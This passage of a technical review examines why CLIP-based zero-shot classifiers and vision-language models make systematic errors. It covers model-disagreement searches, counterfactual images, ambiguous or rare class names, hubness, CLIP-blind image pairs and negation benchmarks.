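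| space bar | the words "space bar" in front of outer space | 1.00 / 0.00 and 0.99 / 0.00 | "an image of a bar in space" | 0.81 / 0.00 and 0.40 / 0.00 |

In the waffle case, CLIP already labeled both starting pictures "waffle iron" with full confidence, while ConvNeXt-B gave that label 51% and 76%. The search lowered ConvNeXt-B's confidence to 1% or less and left CLIP's unchanged, so the waffles alone were enough for CLIP to assign the label.

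But ImageNet has no class called "waffle", so every available answer to a photo of a waffle on a plate is wrong, and "waffle iron" is arguably the closest of the 1,000. As with the giraffe among the pancakes, the probability of 1.00 only means that the other names fit worse. Adding "waffle" to the label set would test this. If the model then predicted "waffle", the original error would be mostly due to the missing label.

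For the bridges, the right answer was on the list. A stone arch bridge belongs in the ImageNet class "viaduct", but CLIP didn't choose it. This is the clearest error of the four. It was also the easiest to find, because CLIP already gave "steel arch bridge" 71% and 86% on the two starting pictures, while ConvNeXt-B gave it 1% or less.

For "wooden spoon", both models began with probabilities between 72% and 99%. By the end of the search, the picture showed a wooden table and a spoon that was no longer wooden. Both words of the class name still fit something in the picture, but not the same object.

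Neither model recognised a keyboard's space bar in the starting pictures, where CLIP gave the class 9% and 2%. The search then arrived at the words "space bar" in front of a starry background. This picture combines two possible causes of the error, because the background shows outer space, which is the wrong sense of "space", and the class name is written where the model can read it.

Augustin and colleagues think these errors most likely come from the text embeddings, which would let an image match "waffle iron" through one part of the name and "wooden spoon" through its parts separately. This is plausible, but comparing two whole classifiers can't confirm it, because an image encoder that failed to record which object was wooden could cause the same error even with a perfect text embedding.

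### Checking the errors on real images

The search for real images worked much better for some classes than for others. It found many images that confirmed the errors for "steel arch bridge" and "wooden spoon". For images of waffles, ConvNeXt-B sometimes also gave "waffle iron" a high probability, probably because the ImageNet training photos of waffle irons often contain waffles. A search for disagreement would miss those images because both models make the same error.

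Only a few images fit the "space bar" pattern, and the two shown are weaker evidence than the rest. CLIP gave "space bar" a probability of 0.40, so another class, with a probability of up to 0.60, may have been its top answer.

The retrieval tool also relied on CLIP. It returned images whose embeddings were close to that of the search text, so it favoured images that a CLIP model matched strongly with "waffle" or "arch bridge". Photos of the same things with a weaker match would rank lower, and the tested model might get those right. The retrieved images therefore show that the errors also occur on real photos, but not what share of all waffles or stone bridges the model gets wrong.

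LAION-5B also includes the English image-caption pairs that make up LAION-2B, so the tested model may have trained on some of these images and their captions. If so, that training didn't prevent the mistake.

### Changing the models

When Augustin and colleagues repeated the search with a ViT-B, another supervised ImageNet classifier, in place of ConvNeXt-B, the same errors appeared. On seven of the eight new pictures, CLIP gave the target class a probability of at least 97%, and the ViT-B gave it at most 8%. The exception was a wooden spoon, where CLIP gave the target class only 26%.

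They conclude that the choice of reference model matters little here, because CLIP applies each name to a much wider range of images than supervised classifiers do. The repeated experiment supports this for supervised ImageNet classifiers, but both references had learned what a waffle iron looks like from the same labelled photos. If the reference were a second CLIP model, it might well make the same mistake about waffles, and the search would then have to find a different disagreement.

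In two of the cases, nearly all the gain in the score came from raising CLIP's probability, because the reference model, ConvNeXt-B, gave "steel arch bridge" and "space bar" 1% or less from the start. ConvNeXt-B could still keep the search away from correct pictures, because a picture of a real steel arch bridge would presumably have raised its probability for that class and lowered the score.

Other pairs of models led to quite different pictures. One comparison used two versions of a ViT-S classifier, an ordinary one and one trained to resist adversarial perturbations. The search raised the resistant model's probability for the correct class and lowered the ordinary model's. For cabbages, koalas, brown bears and dugongs, it produced smooth, cartoon-like pictures with little texture. The resistant model assigned the correct class a probability of 66% to 92%, while the ordinary model assigned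 it 6% or less. People would still call these pictures koalas and bears, so the ordinary model, which served as the reference, was wrong.

This result agrees with earlier findings that such training makes a model rely more on shape. Searching in the opposite direction produced pictures with richer texture and visibly different shapes. The method recovered a known difference, which is some reason to trust it on CLIP, where nobody knew the answer beforehand.

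A ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B, both trained on ImageNet, differed in smaller ways. ConvNeXt-B recognised colourful shower curtains that the ViT-B didn't, and the reverse was true of grey ones. The ViT-B classified a close-up of a cat's face with large green eyes as a tabby, while ConvNeXt-B favoured a more distant view in which the eyes weren't visible. The search for goblets that only ConvNeXt-B would recognise produced images of empty wine glasses, which ConvNeXt-B labelled "goblet" and the ViT-B labelled "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both labels as wrong.

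The search doesn't always succeed. In a search for pictures of goblets that only the ViT-B would classify as goblets, ConvNeXt-B still gave the two resulting pictures goblet probabilities of 81% and 68%. One of them had the same probabilities as its starting picture, to two decimals.

### Why CLIP confuses viaducts with steel arch bridges

Augustin and colleagues measured how often the bridge error occurs on ImageNet's labelled photos of viaducts. The zero-shot CLIP classifier labelled seven of the 50 "viaduct" validation images (14%) as "steel arch bridge". With so few photos, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 26%.

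Visual counterfactuals were used to find out what misled the model. These are realistic versions of a photo, changed as little as possible to get a different answer from the classifier. For example, if CLIP calls a stone bridge a "steel arch bridge", the counterfactual shows what the bridge would have to look like for CLIP to answer "viaduct".

Making one starts with inversion: the program looks for a starting latent and null texts from which Stable Diffusion reproduces the original photo $\hat x$. Another model, HQ-SAM, marks which part of the photo is the object. The program then adjusts the generator's inputs to maximise

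$$\log p_f(y|x)-d(x,\hat x)$$

where y is the class that the changed picture should get. The distance d counts differences outside the object, both in the pixels and in the latent. The bridge may change a lot, but changes to the river and the sky around it are costly.

This approach produces fairly believable pictures, at least when used with a supervised classifier. Thirty volunteers judged 76.0% of its changed ImageNet photos realistic, compared with 40.4% for an earlier method. The test included only cases in which both methods had brought the new class to a probability of 0.8, so these rates apply only to successful changes.

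Augustin and colleagues show altered versions of two bridge photos. For the photo from LAION-5B, CLIP's prediction went from 99% "steel arch bridge" to 99% "viaduct". For the one from ImageNet, it went from 82% "steel arch bridge" and 18% "viaduct" to 1% and 99%. The shape of the arch changed in both, and the researchers infer that CLIP uses this shape to tell the classes apart. CLIP also classifies narrow stone bridges as steel arch bridges. If the inference is right, CLIP relies more on the arch than on the material, even though the class name specifies steel.

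Two examples are too few to establish that the shape of the arch causes the error. A counterfactual shows one change that is enough to switch the answer, but other changes might also switch it. Redrawing an arch can also alter the stonework or the number of openings. A firmer test would compare error rates across photos of stone bridges with differently shaped arches.

Someone should also inspect the seven misclassified photos, because some of the viaducts may have ambiguous or wrong labels. Augustin and colleagues made counterfactuals for the errors of EVA02-L, an ImageNet classifier with 90.05% accuracy, and found that such labels caused most of them. Testing ConvNeXt-B on the same 50 photos would also show how much of the 14% error rate is peculiar to CLIP.

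### Errors the method is likely to find or miss

Augustin and colleagues measured only one error rate for CLIP, the 14%. The evidence for each of the other three errors is a handful of pictures. All four class names are also compounds of two or three words, the kind of name whose parts one would expect to cause trouble. Running the search on a random sample of the 1,000 classes and counting the failures would better show how common such errors are.

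The generator has its own bias. Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with OpenAI's CLIP text encoder, and the tested model uses a different CLIP text encoder. If CLIP text encoders generally mishandle "space bar", the generator will make a similar error with its prompt, and the search will start close to this type of error. The low starting probabilities for "space bar" fit this explanation. The method may therefore be especially good at finding confusions over names, so its results don't reliably show how common these confusions are compared with other kinds of error.

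The starting prompt has a similar effect. Every search starts from a picture of the named class and takes only 15 steps. If the model also mistook some kind of cloud for a space bar, the search would probably not reach a picture of such a cloud.

The method also can't find errors on things that Stable Diffusion can't draw. Augustin and colleagues say they didn't run into this when they looked for disagreements, but it did affect the counterfactuals. For "Clumber", a breed of spaniel, the edited prompt produced a person, because Stable Diffusion didn't connect the word with dogs. They also mention computing time as a drawback and suggest faster generators.

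### The same idea on a larger scale

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) followed that suggestion with a generator that produces a picture in a single step. They applied it to vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. They always asked "Can you see a {object} in this image?" and looked for pictures without the object for which the model still answered yes.

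An object detector called OWLv2 took over the role of the reference model. For a picture x, the search minimised

$$-\log p_{\text{vlm}}(\text{Yes}\,|\,x)-\log\big(1-p_{\text{det}}(\text{object}\,|\,x)\big)$$

The sum is small only when the vision-language model assigns a high probability to the object being present and the detector assigns a low one. Without the detector, the search could succeed by generating images that contain the object.

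For each of 380 kinds of object, the search started from 50 prompts written by a language model. It used each finished picture to find 20 similar real images in ReLAION-5B, a later release of LAION-5B. It kept an image if the vision-language model answered yes and the detector gave the object a confidence below 0.1. It then fetched 50 more images similar to each one it kept, to see whether the mistake recurred, and clustered those that caused the same mistake. Such a cluster is close to a systematic error.

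Augustin and colleagues ran this on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT and found more than 19,000 clusters with about 950,000 images. These totals include results from a simpler variant that searched for real images directly with the 50 prompts, without optimisation. For PaliGemma, the prompts alone led to 99,300 images and the optimised pictures to 221,700. For the two LLaVA-NeXT models, optimisation increased the number of images by about 55% and 70%.

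The optimised pictures also revealed stranger mistakes. PaliGemma detected a leopard in photos of beads, perhaps because some beads, called "leopard beads", have a leopard pattern. One LLaVA-NeXT model detected a dam in pictures of natural waterfalls and cartoon dragons. The prompts alone had uncovered only the waterfall error.

The model could always answer no in these experiments, so a missing label can't explain its mistakes. They don't prove that CLIP would still make its waffle error with a better label set, since a vision-language model reaches its answer differently from a zero-shot classifier. DASH also still uses CLIP similarity to find its real images, and if the detector misses an object, a correct yes will look like an error. Augustin and colleagues set the detector's threshold very low to make this rare, which also discards some genuine errors.

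The images also caused errors in seven other vision-language models, including the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B. Training PaliGemma further on the images that had caused its errors made it less likely to report objects that weren't there.

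## How do class names cause errors?

A zero-shot CLIP classifier distinguishes its classes only by their names. The embedding of a name like "viaduct" depends on how people used the word in the training captions, and they may have used it rarely or for something other than what the class contains.

### A missing name

Suppose someone sorts bakery photos using the names "French loaf", "pretzel" and "bagel", and one photo shows a croissant. With the invented cosines below and a logit scale of 100, the classifier labels the photo "French loaf" with 94% confidence. Adding "croissant" to the list of names changes the label.

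| Name | Cosine with the photo | Probability without "croissant" | Probability with "croissant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| croissant | 0.30 | not on the list | 87% |
| French loaf | 0.28 | 94% | 12% |
| pretzel | 0.25 | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| bagel | 0.24 | 1.7% | 0.2% |

If a class has probability p and someone adds a name whose cosine is higher by δ, the new probability is

$$p'=\frac{p}{1+p\,e^{t\delta}}$$

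Here t is the logit scale. With δ = 0.02, the probability of "French loaf" falls from 94% to 12%. It would fall to 48% if the new name fit exactly as well as "French loaf" (δ = 0), and to 83% if the new name fit slightly worse (δ = −0.02).

Adding "waffle" to the ImageNet names would therefore be an easy test of CLIP's waffle error. The drawback of keeping it as a lasting fix is that CLIP could assign any added name to pictures it used to classify correctly.

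### Words with two meanings

ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, as Radford and colleagues noted when they introduced CLIP. In the template "a photo of a crane", both classes produce the same sentence and so the same embedding. They then tie on every picture, and the classifier can't give either one a probability above 50%. If it always breaks the tie the same way, it can get at most 50 of 100 photos right when half show birds and half show machines, however well the image encoder separates the two.

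The problem is less obvious when only one of the meanings is on the list. Captions use "crane" for both the bird and the machine, so training pulls the text embedding towards two very different groups of pictures. In an idealised case where the two groups lie at right angles and the text embedding is halfway between them, its cosine with each is 0.71, whereas a word with only one meaning could reach 1. A photo of the bird may therefore match "heron", which has only one meaning, better than "crane".

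Radford and colleagues addressed ambiguous class names by adding the category to the prompt template. "Boxer" could mean an athlete or a dog, but "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet" leaves little doubt that it means the dog. A single template works when all the classes belong to one category, like the breeds in a pet dataset. ImageNet includes both animals and machines, so someone has to clarify each ambiguous name separately.

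### Names that match in parts

Comparing CLIP with a supervised classifier turned up images of spoons on wooden tables that CLIP labelled "wooden spoon". The training loss does little to discourage this error. CLIP can usually find the right caption in a batch just by detecting that a picture contains something wooden and a spoon, because hardly any other caption in the batch will mention both.

CLIP presumably interprets very common compounds like "hot dog" correctly, because the phrase appears in enough captions of sausages for the text encoder to learn it as a unit. For a rare compound, the encoder relies mostly on the separate words.

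### Names too technical or too broad

Archives and museums catalogue photographs with fixed vocabularies written by specialists. Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues (2026), in *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures*, tested CLIP on terms from one of these, the Art and Architecture Thesaurus. They used each term to search three collections of black-and-white photographs and checked whether the right photos came up first. The collections were a German colonial archive, the work of a Catalan press photographer, and post-war Dutch press photos. This task differs from choosing among class names, but it relies on the same cosine similarities.

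A term's visual coherence is the average cosine similarity between its photos. Its text-image alignment is the cosine similarity between its text embedding and the average embedding of its photos. Across all terms, the correlation between the two measures was −0.03, so a term can score low on one but not the other.

Within each of the classes "featherwork", "mineheads" and "fishing tackle", the photos had similar embeddings, but the embedding of the class name was far from them. For broad terms like "military personnel" and "exhibitions", the name was close to the average photo, but the photos were scattered. "Elections" and "broadcasting" had both problems.

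In two of the three collections, terms like "featherwork", which have similar photos but a distant name, did worse than terms that failed on both measures. Sebastian and colleagues scored each search with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant photos near the top of the first ten results. Terms like "featherwork" scored 0.027 and 0.034 in those two collections, compared with 0.051 and 0.044 for the terms that failed on both. In the Dutch collection the order was reversed, with scores of 0.162 and 0.114 respectively. The researchers' explanation is that a tight group of photos far from its name misses the top ranks all at once, while a scattered group leaves a few photos near the name by chance.

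A classifier would probably make a systematic error on featherwork if all photos of it have similar embeddings and the embedding of its name is far from them. A rival name that scores higher than "featherwork" on one photo would then score higher on most of the others too.

Names that will fail are hard to identify from the vocabulary alone. More specific terms tended to have more similar photos (a correlation of 0.25), but specificity had almost no correlation with search score (0.003). Finding out whether a name such as "minehead" works requires testing it on pictures of mineheads.

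### Abstract categories

Some class names don't refer to any particular thing in a picture. Earlier work that Sebastian and colleagues cite found that searches ranked the right photo first only one-fifth as often for conceptual queries, such as "working class life", as for caption-like ones, such as "people chopping vegetables".

Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, tested CLIP on an abstract category, engagement, with four levels from "not engaged" to "highly engaged". They gave it 300 webcam frames of students and three sets of wordings for the levels. With the best set, CLIP labeled 37.0% of the frames correctly, compared with 35.3% for always answering "engaged".

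All the cosine similarities between frames and texts lay within a range of about 0.07, which isn't narrow for CLIP. At a scale of 100, a gap of 0.07 gives odds of about 1,100 to 1, and the cosines in the croissant example span only 0.06. Goyal and colleagues, however, take the range as a sign that CLIP treats the four levels as near-synonyms.

Their other observation is more telling. The same text tended to win whatever the student's actual level, and the wording decided which text it was: "engaged" with the first set and "barely engaged" with the second. (They also write that the correct text never scored highest for any level. This can't be quite right, because a text that wins everywhere also wins for the level it describes.)

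The class names may not be the only problem here. When Goyal and colleagues plotted the image embeddings, the frames grouped by the student's appearance, and the four engagement levels were mixed within every group. If the embeddings contain little information about engagement, no wording of the class names will help. But a two-dimensional plot can hide a pattern in the full embeddings, so training a simple classifier on them would be a firmer test.

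On 1,168 photos of whole classrooms, CLIP's accuracy at rating engagement ranged from 14.4% to 67.3% depending only on the wording of the levels. The plainest wording, which ran from "not engaged at all" to "highly engaged", did worst. Even the best wording was only 12.8 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the highest level, which would have scored 54.5%.

The best wording would have been hard to guess beforehand. The correct labels came from visible behaviour, such as raising a hand or using a phone, yet the set of texts that mentioned this behaviour had an accuracy of 24.7%. The best set, which described "bored, disinterested" or "excited, curious" students, reached 67.3%. Goyal and colleagues compared the wordings on the same photos they used to report accuracy, so the best set might do worse on new photos.

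### Names rare in the training captions

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how CLIP's accuracy on a class depends on how often the class appears in the training data. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, most of them class names or nouns from captions. They counted how often each concept appeared in the tested models' training datasets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. A pair counted only if the caption contained the concept's name and an image-tagging program found the concept in the picture.

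The second condition matters for compound names. The caption search splits "space bar" into two words, so it would match a caption about a bar with space for fifty guests. The image tagger should then reject the image-caption pair because the picture shows no keyboard.

Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\,\log_{10} n$$

where n is the number of matching pairs and a and b depend on the model and the training data. Each tenfold increase in n adds the same b points. With invented numbers, if classes with 1,000 pairs average 50% and b is 10 points, a class needs 10,000 pairs to reach 60% and 100,000 to reach 70%.

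Models might be more accurate on frequent concepts only because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million image-text pairs most similar to the test data from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy dropped a lot, but it was still higher for more frequent concepts. The same was true of models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a different mix of concepts.

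The straight line describes average accuracy over groups of concepts with similar counts, so it can't predict the accuracy for a single name. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. A wormsnake looks much like other small brown snakes, so it would probably be hard to recognise even with plenty of photos.

Over two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare compared with the size of the dataset. Mostly the same concepts were rare in each dataset (correlations between datasets were 0.63 to 0.97), so switching to a model trained on another web collection is unlikely to help much. Udandarao and colleagues gathered 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and tested 40 CLIP models on them. The models were up to 20 points less accurate on these pictures than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet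 went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap seems to narrow as models improve.

*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, another 2024 study, includes examples of GPT-4V and LLaVA 1.5 mistaking rare things for similar-looking common ones. These models write their answers instead of comparing embeddings, but a zero-shot classifier with both the rare and the common name among its classes could easily make the same mistakes.

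Later work on archives supports this. Sebastian and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which CLIP found photos for frequent terms like "aircraft" much more reliably than for rare ones like "war bonds". In their own experiments, frequency only partly explained the results. When they trained CLIP further on archive photos using two methods, terms with more training photos tended to improve more under one method (a correlation of 0.22) but not under the other (0.03).

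### Names in other languages

A word may be common in its own language but rare in the training captions. In *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) tested three models with class names in four languages. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes such as "ship" and "frog".

| Model | English | French | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
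| CLIP | 89.0% | 86.0% | 33.7% | 9.1% |
| SigLIP | 92.2% | 84.1% | 91.3% | 15.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 93.9% | 92.2% | 93.9% | 10.2% |

The image encoder produces the same embedding of a photo whatever language the class names are in, so the text side must cause the differences in accuracy between languages. In Swahili, CLIP's accuracy was slightly below the 10% it would get by always giving the same answer.

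As Hofman and colleagues point out, Swahili uses one word for both birds and aeroplanes. The two classes therefore get the same score on every picture, as the two cranes do. But a model that lost one of the ten classes this way could still reach an accuracy of 90%. The rest of the drop must have another cause, most likely that the text encoders saw very little Swahili in training. SigLIP 2 was trained on captions in many languages and still got only 10.2%, so a model described as multilingual may not cover a particular language.

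Medical terms, like foreign words, can be unfamiliar to a text encoder. On photos of skin lesions, with classes such as "melanocytic nevi" (moles), CLIP was right 24.7% of the time and SigLIP 2 only 11.7%, although SigLIP 2 is far more accurate than CLIP on ordinary pictures. BiomedCLIP, which was trained on 15 million figures and captions from medical articles, was right 45.9% of the time. Its image encoder was also trained on medical pictures, so familiarity with the terms doesn't fully explain its higher accuracy.

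### Names that attract too many pictures

A name can also cause errors on pictures that have nothing to do with it. Write a picture's embedding as x = m + r, where m is the average embedding of all the pictures and r is what sets this picture apart. Its similarity to the text embedding $t_c$ of class c is then

$$x\cdot t_c = m\cdot t_c + r\cdot t_c$$

The first term is the same for every picture, so it favours some classes whatever the picture shows. At a scale of 100, an advantage of 0.02 multiplies a class's odds by about 7. When a few texts match far more than their share of pictures, researchers call this hubness, a term from the study of nearest neighbours in high-dimensional data.

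In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) counted how often the model predicts each class. They summarised the counts with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all classes get equally many predictions and close to 1 if one class out of many gets them all. CIFAR-100 has the same number of test images for each of its 100 classes, so a perfect classifier would score 0. An ordinary CLIP classifier scored 0.27, so it already favours some names over others.

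Most of the study concerns what happens when people try to improve CLIP by closing the "modality gap". Image embeddings and text embeddings lie in separate regions, and g is the difference between their averages. The simplest correction moves every image embedding by −αg and every text embedding by +αg, so that the two averages meet at α = 0.5. Multiplying out the corrected similarity gives

$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t_c+\alpha g)=x\cdot t_c+\alpha\,x\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c-\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

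For a given picture, the only added term that differs between classes is $-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c$, so the correction gives each class a bonus or penalty that does not depend on the picture.

A mild correction helped. At the best setting, it fixed 3,487 wrong answers across ten datasets and made 1,556 correct answers wrong. At the worst setting, it made 33,804 correct answers wrong, and the classifier assigned an average of 67% of those pictures to the five most favoured classes. Two of the datasets have only ten classes, so five classes would receive more than half of the pictures there even without hubs. At α = 0.5, the correction lowered accuracy by an average of 15.1 points.

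Sato and colleagues could partly predict the hubs from the formula, and classes with a larger bonus received more predictions (an average correlation of 0.74). When they subtracted the bonus again, predictions became less concentrated on every dataset, and most datasets regained some of the lost accuracy. This is good evidence about what caused these hubs, but the correction had created them, so the result doesn't show how many of an ordinary CLIP classifier's errors come from hubs.

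### Renaming and describing classes

The most direct way to fix errors caused by a rare class name is to replace it with a more common synonym. REAL-Prompt, a method from *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024), gets synonyms for each class name from ChatGPT and uses the one that occurs most often in the training captions. For example, "sand martin" can replace "bank swallow", another name for the same bird.

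Common words often have several meanings, so a frequent synonym can be ambiguous in the same way as "crane". REAL-Prompt therefore uses CLIP's text encoder to discard synonyms that are easy to confuse with other classes, and its accuracy depends heavily on this step. Even the most frequent synonym for a class can mislead CLIP. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, "space bar" was the most frequent synonym for its class, and two image generators drew it correctly from that name. The same name led CLIP to pictures of outer space.

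Averaging over 80 templates raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. It reduces the effect of any one template's wording, but it doesn't fix a rare or ambiguous class name, because all 80 sentences contain the same name. Udandarao and colleagues found the same dependence on frequency whether they used bare names, a single template or 80 templates. The models that did up to 20 points worse on rare concepts were using all 80.

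Another approach is to have a language model describe each class, mentioning features such as a wing shape or a striped tail. Sato and colleagues averaged the embeddings of five descriptions per class on CIFAR-100, which raised CLIP's accuracy from 62.3% to 63.5%. The descriptions didn't prevent hubs either, since accuracy still fell to 46.3% with the strong gap correction. CIFAR-100 has mostly everyday classes, and descriptions might help more with bird species whose names don't describe their appearance.

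Roth and colleagues found in 2023 that adding random words to a class name can help as much as adding descriptions from a language model. Some of the benefit of descriptions may therefore come from averaging over several texts, whatever they say. To show that the content of the descriptions helped, a study should compare their gain with the gain from the same number of random additions.

Training on labelled pictures helps more than any of these changes to the text, but the result is no longer a zero-shot classifier. Sebastian and colleagues raised the average search score from 0.114 to about 0.25 by training the model further on archive photos. This training moved the names closer to their photos but had little effect on how similar the photos were to each other, so it should help a name like "featherwork" more than one like "exhibitions", whose photos have little in common.

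## Which differences between images or captions does CLIP miss?

Better class names can fix some of a zero-shot classifier's mistakes, but they can't help if the image encoder gives two different pictures the same embedding. If a dog facing left and a dog facing right share an embedding, they have the same cosine similarity to "a dog facing left" and to every other text. The classifier then gives both pictures the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

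In practice such embeddings are close rather than identical. Let u and v be the embeddings of two pictures, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ the embeddings of the texts that describe them. The classifier gets both pictures right only if

$$u\cdot(t_1-t_2)>0>v\cdot(t_1-t_2)$$

So the boundary between the two texts has to pass between u and v. At a cosine of 0.95, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-0.95)}\approx 0.32$, so a boundary can fit there, but the one the text encoder produces may lie elsewhere.

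The same problem can arise with captions. If "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" have the same embedding, CLIP gives them the same score for every image, as it does for the two ImageNet classes called "crane".

### Pictures with nearly the same embedding

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Shengbang Tong and colleagues searched ImageNet and a collection of web images for pictures that CLIP fails to tell apart. They embedded each picture with OpenAI's CLIP L/14 and with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for DINOv2. They called these "CLIP-blind pairs". When the encoders disagree this much, at least one is probably wrong, but a person still has to look at the pictures because DINOv2 may separate them over a trivial difference.

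To make the MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) test, the researchers chose 150 pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing scores 25%. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so they got at least 91% of the pairs right. GPT-4V, tested in late 2023, got 38.7% of the pairs right. Gemini was the only other model that did better than guessing.

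GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns: orientation, presence of specific features, state, count, position, colour, physical structure, text and viewpoint. The researchers turned some of the questions into short descriptions to test CLIP models directly. This version, MMVP-VLM, has 15 pairs of pictures for each pattern, and a model has to match both pictures in a pair with their descriptions.

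| Model | ImageNet accuracy | All nine patterns | Colour | State | Count | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP L/14 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| SigLIP SO/14 | 82.0% | 37.8% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| EVA02 bigE/14 | 82.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| DFN H/14 | 83.4% | 39.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

The first row is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers picked pairs of pictures that confuse this very model, which partly explains the result. They report that larger models and more data helped with colour and state but not with the other seven patterns.

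The scores for single patterns are rough. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting them individually, because each pair is worth 6.67 points. For example, OpenAI's L/14 scored 53.3% on colour and a version that takes larger images scored 20.0%, a difference of five pairs.

Further training has helped somewhat. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) describes a way to make CLIP's image embeddings more like DINOv2's, which raised three CLIP models' scores by 2.2 to 3.0 points, or three to four more of the 135 pairs. In *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025), training with edited images and long captions raised an L/14 model from 18.5% to 30.4%, and the SigLIP 2 version reached 36.3%.

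### Language models that use CLIP's image encoder

*Eyes Wide Shut?* found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two language models that use a CLIP image encoder, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.71. Each correlation is based on only nine patterns. Google's Bard and Gemini had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72, although Google had not said which encoder they used. Some patterns may be hard for most models.

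Changing the encoder is a better test of whether CLIP causes the errors. When the researchers replaced 75% of the CLIP features in LLaVA with DINOv2 features, its MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but its instruction-following score fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Alternating the two sets of features gave an MMVP score of 16.7% without lowering the instruction-following score. *TULIP* (2025) also reports that DINOv2 helps on MMVP but does worse than CLIP-style encoders on tasks that depend on language.

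The encoder is only part of the explanation. At the same image size, LLaVA scored 6.0% and its successor LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, both with CLIP features. These language models receive several hundred vectors per picture, one for each small region, whereas a zero-shot classifier uses a single embedding. The regional vectors may still contain details that the single embedding has lost. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP with the Same Vision Encoder* (2024) makes the same point about the encoder in its title.

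### Captions with nearly the same embedding

The search for CLIP-blind pairs grew out of earlier work on text. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced MultiMon, a program that searches for sentences with different meanings but similar CLIP embeddings.

MultiMon compares all pairs of sentences in a collection and keeps those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 under DistilRoBERTa, a language model that has never been trained on images. It then selects the 150 remaining pairs with the highest CLIP similarity and prompts a language model such as GPT-4 to identify the kinds of difference CLIP has missed. Finally, GPT-4 writes new sentence pairs for each kind, and MultiMon counts how many have a CLIP cosine similarity above 0.88.

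GPT-4 named 14 kinds of difference and wrote 82 new pairs for each. All the pairs that differed by a negation passed the 0.88 threshold, as did 99% of those with different quantifiers ("few" and "many"), 92% with swapped roles, 90% with different spatial relations and 72% with different numbers. Only 35% of the pairs with different attributes, such as colour or size, passed. For words with two meanings, 1% of the pairs passed, probably because the rest of the sentence made the meaning clear.

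The scraped pairs were essential. Without them, language models guessed only two of the 14 kinds.

To test whether a high cosine similarity between two sentences leads to errors in use, Tong and colleagues gave 100 of the new pairs to image generators. Two of the researchers judged the images without knowing where the sentences came from. At least one image was wrong for 80% of the pairs, compared with about 20% for pairs from a version of MultiMon that started with random captions.

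Not all of these errors come from CLIP. Sentences that had caused errors in CLIP-based generators also failed about 70% of the time in DALL-E 3 and in DeepFloyd, which uses a different text encoder. Tong and colleagues had already chosen these sentences as illustrations, so the rate for ordinary sentences could be lower.

### Why training rarely needs these distinctions

CLIP can usually find the right caption in a batch from the things the caption mentions. Suppose a picture has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its caption, "a dog chasing a cat", and 0.10 with each of the other 31,999 captions. At a logit scale of 100, the right caption gets more than 99.99% of the probability. A text encoder that ignored word order would do just as well.

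The encoder would fail only if the batch also contained "a cat chasing a dog". That caption would also get a cosine of 0.30, the probability of the right caption would fall to 50%, and the loss for this picture would rise from less than 0.0001 to 0.69. Two such captions so rarely appear in the same batch that this hardly affects training. Researchers say that such an encoder treats a caption as a "bag of words", a term that *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) applied to these models.

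An encoder may still record a distinction that the classifier can't use. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that the image embeddings and the text embeddings each contain information about attributes, such as which object is red, but that the two don't line up when CLIP compares them. This is compatible with MultiMon's results, because two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9 still differ. It would also explain why the boundary between two texts can fail to separate two pictures whose embeddings differ.

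### Negation

People seldom write captions about what is missing from a picture. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a figure that at most 0.7% of the training captions contain negation.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a negation test with 79,000 examples. In one task, the model chooses among four descriptions that differ in what they affirm or deny, so guessing scores 25%. The best of five small CLIP models scored 39%. Larger models didn't do better, and neither did SigLIP.

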